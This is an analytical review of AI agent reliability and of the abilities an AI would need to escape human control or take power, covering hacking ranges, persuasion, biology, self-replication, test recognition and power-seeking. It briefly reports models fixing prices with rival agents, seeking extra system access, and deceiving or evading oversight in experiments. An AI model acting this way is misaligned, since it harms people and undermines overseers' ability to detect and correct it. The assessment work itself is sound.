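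The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the model. METR provides some direct evidence for this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, each of these tasks would be close to a coin toss, and fewer than one in ten would give the same result in all six attempts, rather than the roughly two in three that METR found.

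Differences of this kind would lower the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, regardless of task length. Its overall success rate would be 50% on tasks of about 66 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 11 minutes. The 80% horizon would be about one sixth of the 50% horizon instead of about one third, even though the agent fails at a constant rate on each kind of task.

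This explanation is an inference, and METR has not shown it to be the cause. Mistakes in the estimated human times would also flatten the curve, and so would broken tasks that nobody could solve. If the explanation is right, much of what looks like unreliability on long tasks is jaggedness, meaning that the agent keeps failing at the same tasks and repeated attempts at them would help little.

The shape of the curve matters even more at high success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while METR's formula with Claude Opus 4.5's slope gives less than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. So nobody knows how long a task a frontier model can complete almost every time.

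### Long jobs outside the test suite

METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is rarely true of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed without help on tasks the company's researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

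These figures also don't fit a constant failure rate well. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, and 46% squared is 21%, well below the 35% OpenAI estimates. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may also have chosen long tasks they expected an agent to manage, which would have raised the success rate on long tasks.

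In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. After adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the difference arises because METR timed people without background knowledge, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

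Naam also claims that real-world progress is much slower than forecast. He is right about the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon seems to have grown quickly. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they match the pattern in METR's 2025 tests, when agents became able to do many longer jobs without becoming dependable on short ones.

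The gap between models and people is clearer on open-ended tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomes the more creative tests and isn't surprised that models fall short on them. Both exercises test judgement more than endurance, so a model that worked for longer wouldn't necessarily do better.

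METR has also compared what people and agents achieve with the same budget. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Agents achieved more than people on budgets up to $3,300 at most, and people achieved more on larger ones. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra.

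The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. At its release in October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. Models at the time had 50% horizons of over two hours, so the result shows how far success on real commissions could lag behind success on tests. Newer agents may do much better.

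### Running a shop

Small mistakes can add up when a model runs a business over time. In the first round of Anthropic's shop experiment, Claude sold some goods at a loss. Anthropic described a second round in December 2025, in which the shop had newer models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive, and made money in most weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent helped little because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that it was supposed to control.

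Procedures worked less well against people who wanted the shop to fail. The Wall Street Journal let the agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, and journalists talked it into giving its stock away, partly by showing it forged company documents. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red. The experiment supports Toner's point about hostile settings, since determined customers could still manipulate an agent that had learned to run a shop for colleagues.

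Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, also built a simulated version called Vending-Bench, which lets researchers compare many runs. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first study, in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with less money than it started with. In one run, the model mistook the daily fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

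The agent often broke down by misreading a delivery date, assuming that goods had arrived, and never recovering from the confusion. This looks like the failure that Sinha and colleagues found in their running totals, where one mistake made others more likely. A shortage of memory was probably not the main cause, because the breakdowns didn't cluster at the point where the model ran out of room for its earlier conversation.

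Later models kept the business going for longer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran it for a simulated year in the second version of the test, increasing its balance from $500 to about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so the model's decisions were still far from the best available.

### Does reliability need new ideas?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in April 2025 that agents have a "capability-reliability gap", meaning they can do a task but can't be trusted to do it every time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether developers could close this gap with existing methods. Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power would be enough without innovations. He also thought the consequences of errors explained which agents people found useful. A research assistant that makes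 a mistake produces a flawed report, which the user can correct, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake spends real money.

Cotra replied that the problem might come down to one or two missing abilities, mainly noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples. She thought models were already superhuman at some specific tasks, such as coding, but below human level at these abilities. Once they reached human level at them, their reliability might improve without developers having to train away each kind of failure separately. Simple arithmetic supports her view, since an agent that corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes can work ten times as long before one goes uncorrected.

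Test results since then favour Cotra. The paper that introduced time horizons attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The longest 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes in spring 2025 to about 4 hours a year later. Narayanan could still be right about new ideas, because developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether these gains required any.

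Other evidence is closer to Narayanan's view. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, measured how consistent, robust, predictable and safe agents are, not only how often they succeed. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. The models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's October figures show a similar pattern, with far more success on long jobs but little change at the 80% level.

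Cotra suggested two results that might change Narayanan's mind, and he agreed that either would be strong evidence. One was an agent that could reliably do something like planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. The other was a general personal assistant that worked well from the start at tasks like sending emails and booking flights. Both are better tests of the disagreement than a longer time horizon on software tasks, because they involve other people, unclear goals and mistakes that cost money.

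### Planning against opponents

METR's chart measures whether a model can carry out a long task, but hardly measures whether it can make a plan that survives other people's efforts to defeat it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. None of the tasks involved cooperating or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers or endanger humanity. That goes too far, since an agent that can't finish a day's programming is unlikely to finish a longer and harder project, though a long time horizon doesn't show that a model can outplan anyone.

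Ability against opponents is also harder to define. Narayanan uses the example of running a successful company, which depends on an advantage over rivals. If everyone has access to the same AI, its advice gives nobody an edge. Cotra accepts this but points out that people might then have to leave their strategy to AI to keep up. A fixed test can't measure this kind of ability, because the difficulty depends on who the opponents are and what tools they have.

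A few experiments include rivals. In a version of Vending-Bench where several agents run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded the others to fix prices. Price-fixing is a simple strategy, and it worked with other AI models in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against experienced managers or a competition authority.

Cybersecurity offers a better test design. Narayanan describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that ended in 2016. Each automated system had to defend a whole computer system against the others' attacks, often within seconds. Contests like this could measure how long an agent's plan lasts when someone is working against it. Narayanan regrets that, as far as he knows, nobody has repeated it.

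In a takeover attempt, the consequences of a single mistake may matter more than the length of the task. An AI system that had to hide its intentions for a month would need a high success rate at avoiding detection, which the 50% horizon doesn't measure. A model that can complete a week-long programming task half the time might still reveal its intentions on the first day. Whether one mistake would end the attempt depends on how closely people were watching and whether the system could recover.

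## Which abilities would an AI need to seize power, and which has it reached?

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control or take power. In tests, the best models have reached or passed expert level at some of these abilities. They can take over a simulated company network that nobody is defending, and in text conversations they change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. They have done less well at copying themselves to other computers, and researchers have hardly any evidence about abilities such as long-range strategy.

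### What the lists include

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave an influential early list of six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (an AI making itself or other AI systems smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a newer list of seven abilities. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) cites a third list, of five abilities, by researchers at an organisation called AIRE.

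| Ability | Bostrom (2014) | Bengio and colleagues (2026) | AIRE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting towards goals | Strategising | Agentic capabilities | Agency |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion, deception, theory of mind | Deception |
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Not in the table | – |
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | – | AI research and development |
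| Other science and technology | Technology research | – | – |
| Creating wealth | Economic productivity | – | – |
| Copying itself | – | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Understanding its own situation | – | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
| Avoiding oversight | – | Oversight evasion | – |

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Situational awareness is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it.

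All three lists include planning and some way of influencing people. Many of the differences arise because Bostrom asked how an AI system could gain power over the world, so he included technology and wealth, while Bengio and colleagues asked how AI systems could get outside anyone's control, so they included copying and avoiding oversight. A program running on hidden servers might be beyond anyone's control but have no power over governments or armies, so a takeover would probably require both kinds of ability.

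The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), focuses on where people deploy a system, which tools and resources they give it access to, and which actions they authorise. Such access can make an ability unnecessary. For example, an agent that already has an administrator's password doesn't need to be good at hacking. Stix and colleagues think researchers understand too little about the role of a system's abilities, and they deliberately don't specify which combinations or levels would be dangerous.

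Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about which combination of abilities loss of control would require, and how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues found the same disagreement in the definitions they reviewed. Some researchers write as if the danger begins once AI is more intelligent than humans, and others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Under the more demanding definitions, a model that beats human experts at a few tasks could still be far from dangerous. The level Russell's definition requires would depend on how well people defend themselves, so no fixed test score could show whether a model had reached it.

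Ability is only one of three conditions Bengio and colleagues set out. A system would also have to be inclined to use its abilities against people, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that models showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They based this partly on agents reliably failing at longer tasks, but that evidence is now out of date, since the best models can reportedly finish some software tasks that take a person a working week.

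### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

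In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos did better in May. But the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

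AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Administrators have a dedicated, protected workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software watches for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through the network, and it gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

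| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
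| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is good evidence of reliability on this network, though a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all twelve.

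GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives the time of the model's fastest run, "just over five hours". Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

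No published account says how long people take to complete Zero Energy. The nearest thing to a comparison is a review of the design by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Reviewing a design is different from spending days attacking the finished network, so this doesn't show that the models are better than the best human hackers.

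The test was also easier than a real attack. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and there was no security team to notice the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who for these reasons doesn't think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help. AISI considers its results a minimum, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

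Avoiding detection may be the models' weak point. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, scores hacking skills separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Models can therefore be jagged within a single field, and a system seeking power would badly need the skill that lags here. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to respond.

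Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but Irregular used different targets and may not have counted a network without security staff as fully hardened.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

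The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
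| AI models | 12.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was, and none exceeded the AI average. The 275 included 43 debaters who were coached before returning for the second experiment. During the coaching, they practised against the AI, saw its instructions and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about one point after coaching, which could be chance.

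The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI system seeking power would have no reason to write slowly, so it would keep its advantage in text. It might lose that advantage in a phone call or a meeting, because people can't take in speech as quickly as they can skim text.

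In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the opinion experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

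A takeover might depend on persuading an engineer to break a security rule, which is much harder than changing the opinions of the participants in these experiments. They had signed up to talk to a stranger, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound. But an AI system could talk to thousands of people at once and might need only one of them to agree. Average changes in opinion are a poor guide to how often someone would agree to such a request.

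### Biology

Biology is not on any of the three lists, though it would fall under Bostrom's category of technology research. Biology matters for takeover because an AI that could credibly threaten to release a dangerous pathogen could coerce governments.

Models are well ahead of experts at answering biology questions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge of biology. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, while the best model scored roughly 61%, which is about 60% higher. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models beat the experts by almost 90%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's figures also show models ahead of specialists on weapons-related biology questions.

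Models also help non-experts plan biology experiments. In one AISI study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet. But a workable plan doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, since a non-expert can still contaminate the sample.

AISI reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The correlation is weak evidence that the model made the difference, because more determined people may have asked it more questions. A randomised trial avoids that problem, and Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. Novices attempted laboratory work with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The models made no significant difference to how many completed the whole series of tasks.

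These results are compatible. They suggest that knowledge was not the main obstacle for the novices, or that they couldn't turn good advice into good technique. Toner, who has doubts about AI advice on physical work, would expect this. The trial is relevant to takeover because an AI system without robots would need people to do physical work for it, and the results give an idea of what willing but untrained helpers could do. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more helpful. The trial also doesn't show what an AI system could achieve with trained scientists, whether hired or deceived.

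### Self-replication

A model that could copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control would be hard to shut down. AISI tests parts of this process with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks, and tracks progress on 11 of them. Those 11 cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the network), obtaining computing power, installing the model on the new computers and keeping it running.

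On these 11 tasks, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had rates above 60%. They did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, such as acquiring money and computing power, and struggled to install the model and keep access to the new computers.

AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, with one attempt at each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. More attempts would improve its chances, but each failure could alert somebody. Bengio and colleagues add that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that companies make before renting out computing power. AISI also found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

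These results are more than a year old, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then. Current models would probably score higher on the technical tasks, but it is less clear that they would do better on identity checks, which depend on documents and on how careful the company is. AISI gives no human comparison, and a score of 60% would be easier to interpret if someone had measured how well a skilled engineer does on the same tasks.

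### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test could behave differently than it would in normal use, which could make measurements of all its other abilities less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. They quote written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 raises the possibility that its strange instructions are part of a test.

These examples show that a model can recognise a test, but not how often one does or whether a person would do better. A useful measurement would also have to count false alarms, because a model that labelled every conversation a test would never miss one. Reading a model's reasoning can't settle whether it recognised a test, because it could respond to clues without mentioning them. Azarm and colleagues reviewed their transcripts for signs that models knew they were in an experiment, but that review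 could miss such cases.

In laboratory experiments, models have also deceived people and evaded oversight in simple ways, but Bengio and colleagues found that the models typically failed in basic ways or were detected.

### Abilities that researchers have hardly measured

Most accounts of how an AI system could gain power rely heavily on it gathering resources, but there is little evidence about how well models can do this. RepliBench includes simplified tasks that involve obtaining money and computing power. In the simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit but earned far less than a good strategy could have. Neither test shows whether a model could acquire millions of dollars or a data centre while other people competed for them.

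Azarm and colleagues measured whether models are inclined to take resources, rather than whether they are able to. They put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs. For example, a model might have to create an account that could only read certain files. Also giving itself full control of the machine would count as seeking power. AI judges looked for actions that went beyond the job, and the researchers corrected the judges' results using human ratings.

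Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. When the researchers told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing obvious cases. But the rates are weak evidence of ability, because a model that rarely takes extra access may still be very good at getting it when it tries.

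Long-range strategy is even harder to test, because checking a plan that takes three years to succeed requires either three years or a simulation that people trust. Board games have clear winners, but their rules are fixed and known to both players, while an opponent in politics or war can change the rules, find allies or refuse to play. The competition between vending machines is one of the few tests with rivals, and the models' most notable strategy in it was price-fixing.

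Commanding people requires more than persuading them once. Somebody who donates a few pence after a ten-minute conversation may not follow orders for a year, keep a secret or accept personal danger, so Hackenburg and colleagues' results can't replace a test of leadership. Anthropic's shop experiment didn't test this either, because its AI chief executive managed another AI agent instead of people, and it did little to control that agent.

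There is also little evidence about how well AI can command machines. Google DeepMind's factory system only sorted parts. Running power stations, supply lines or armed drones during a conflict would require handling breakdowns and deliberate interference. Testing this would be expensive and possibly dangerous, which may be one reason no public benchmark exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks on a narrow test of theory of mind. But their scores are capped, so they can't show whether a model understands people better than a skilled negotiator does.

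### The profile across several models

The table compares the best available results to give a rough profile. The confidence ratings in the last column reflect how well each test represents what a takeover would require, not how carefully the researchers ran it.

| Ability | Latest result | Human comparison | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | No timed attempt; specialists reportedly found no complete route | November 2026 | Medium for undefended networks, low for defended ones |
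| Persuasion | Models changed opinions by 12.9 points | Elite debaters, 8.3 points | June 2026, with a follow-up in September | Medium for short text conversations, low for risky requests |
| Biology questions | About 61% | People with doctorates or equivalent, 38% | 2025 | Medium for knowledge, low for practical ability |
| Helping novices in a laboratory | No significant increase in completed work | Novices with only the internet | February 2026, with mid-2025 models | Low for current models |
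| Self-replication | Over 60% on 11 simplified tasks | None | Summer 2025 | Low |
| Recognising tests | Regularly observed, but no rate given | None | February 2026 | Low |
| Long software tasks | Reportedly about a working week | Skilled professionals | September 2026 | Medium for software, low for plans with opponents |
| Resources, strategy and command | No adequate test | None | – | Very low |

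No single model has a result in every row. Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer than most, but AISI's biology and self-replication results cover only models released before it. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in METR's tests. Its partial profile is clearly jagged. It was better than professional canvassers at persuasion, raising three times as much extra money, but it couldn't finish The Last Ones, a network attack that AISI thought an expert could complete in 20 hours. On average, it completed half the steps.

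The profile of GPT-6.2 Astra has even more gaps. Astra has the best hacking result, but it came out after Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, in which the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.4. It is reasonable to guess that Astra is at least as persuasive as GPT-5.4, since newer models usually score higher on most benchmarks. That guess is less certain than one about mathematics or coding, because the studies that found a general factor hardly covered persuasion, and developers may train their models not to manipulate people. To fill in the profile, researchers would have to give one model all of these tests at about the same time, with the same tools and safeguards.

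## Can strong abilities make up for weak ones?

A model that hacks better than most experts but can't keep up a long deception might still be dangerous, depending on whether its strong abilities can make up for its weak ones. They can on a compensatory task, but a non-compensatory task requires every relevant ability to be adequate, so a single gap can ruin the attempt. A takeover would probably include non-compensatory steps, though an AI system might get past a step it is bad at by finding a tool, a person or a different plan.

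### Mean, product and minimum

Suppose an AI system has five abilities, each with a score s between 0 and 1. The mean is the usual compensatory rule:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) ÷ 5

The product is a non-compensatory rule:

s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

The product of the five scores is the chance that a plan succeeds if each score is the chance of getting through one stage, the plan needs all five stages, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others. The minimum is the lowest of the five scores, so the strong abilities have no effect on it.

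The scores in this table are invented.

| Scores | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| The same, with the weakest raised to 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the four strongest raised to 1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Raising the weakest ability from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the product of the five abilities but raises their mean only from 0.81 to 0.93. If a plan needs all five, perfecting the other four barely helps, because the plan's chance of success still can't exceed 0.3.

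The product is exact only if the stages are independent. If every attempt that gets through the hardest stage also gets through the rest, the chance of success is the chance of passing that stage, 30%. If no attempt would fail at more than one stage, the chances of failure add up to 96% and only 4% of attempts succeed. So a plan that needs all five abilities succeeds between 4% and 30% of the time, although the system's average score is 0.81.

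### A stricter score for AGI

The ten-domain AGI score is a mean, so a model can offset a total lack of long-term memory with full marks in mathematics. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a system could then look general while lacking something essential. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term storage.

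Fourati replaces the mean with the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strong scores can offset weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For the invented scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary mean is 0.81, the geometric mean is 0.74 and the harmonic mean is 0.66.

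Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. The coherence-based measure is the average result for all values from −1 to 1.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Most of GPT-5's fall from 58% to 24% comes from its score of zero in one domain, long-term memory storage. A zero in any domain would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. Replacing it with one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%.

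To show the effect of fixing one weakness, Fourati imagines a later model that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary mean would rise by only 3 points, to 61%, but its average over p would rise from 24% to about 55%. The stricter score therefore depends heavily on whether giving a model good notes counts toward its memory score, which researchers dispute.

As a check, Fourati points out that GPT-5's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 10% or 18% depending on the version, is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests are not on a common scale, and OpenAI's models did far better on the same puzzles within months.

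Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each domain, which gives some odd results. GPT-5 recognised speech perfectly and earned 60% for hearing overall, but its hearing score drops almost to zero under this method because it got no marks for rhythm or musical judgement. The lower score may be reasonable for judging whether a system's hearing is human-like, but it would be a poor guide to danger, because an AI wouldn't need musical ability to seize a data centre.

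*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that whether a gain in one area may offset a failure in another depends on how people intend to use the score. It adds that scores from different areas need a common scale before anyone can sensibly add them. Converting a law score and a mathematics score to numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't make 0.05 on one worth the same as 0.05 on the other.

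### Which rule fits real tasks?

Researchers can test the rules by comparing how well each one predicts which questions models get right. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,040 planning problems. In some, the model has to identify which actions are possible now or what an action would change. In others, it has to work out whether a situation can ever arise, or what has to happen at some point in every successful plan.

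They compared two formulas. Here a₁ and a₂ are a model's two abilities, d, d₁ and d₂ are difficulties, and S is again an S-shaped curve. The compensatory formula adds the abilities together:

S(a₁ + a₂ − d)

The non-compensatory formula works out a separate chance for each ability and multiplies the two:

S(a₁ − d₁) × S(a₂ − d₂)

If a hypothetical model has abilities of 3 and −3, and all the difficulties are zero, the compensatory formula gives it a 50% chance of solving the problem and the non-compensatory formula gives it 4.5%. Doubling the stronger ability to 6 raises the compensatory chance to 95%, but the non-compensatory chance to only 4.7%.

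The non-compensatory formula with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-back answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the compensatory one, which did no better than a formula with a single ability. The gap in accuracy is small, but the non-compensatory version also scored better on standard statistical measures that penalise complicated formulas. The ability concerning single actions and their immediate effects improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while the ability concerning the overall structure of a problem hardly improved.

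This is direct evidence that strength in one part of planning may not offset weakness in another. But it comes from 11 open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are far weaker than frontier models. The problems also have fixed rules and no opponents.

Evidence from frontier models is less helpful. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index adds abilities together, and the Lab could not fit a non-compensatory version, in which strong abilities can't make up for weak ones, to its data. This doesn't show that abilities offset one another, because the data was sparse and telling the two versions apart requires many test-takers who are strong in one ability and weak in another.

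Whether strong abilities can make up for weak ones probably depends on the task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) treats the choice of rule for combining abilities as its central modelling decision, because some tasks let one ability offset another, while on other tasks the weakest ability limits performance. It also rates how much of each ability a task demands, from 0 to 5, and a weakness has no effect on a task that rates 0 for that ability. A low score therefore matters for takeover only if the plan needs that ability and nothing else can supply it.

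### The case that gaps protect people

Morris and colleagues observe that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, usually require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A very jagged system would have to rely on people to make up for its weak abilities, and people closely involved in the work have more chances to notice what it is for. On this reasoning, improvement in a model's weakest abilities may be a more worrying sign than further improvement in its strongest.

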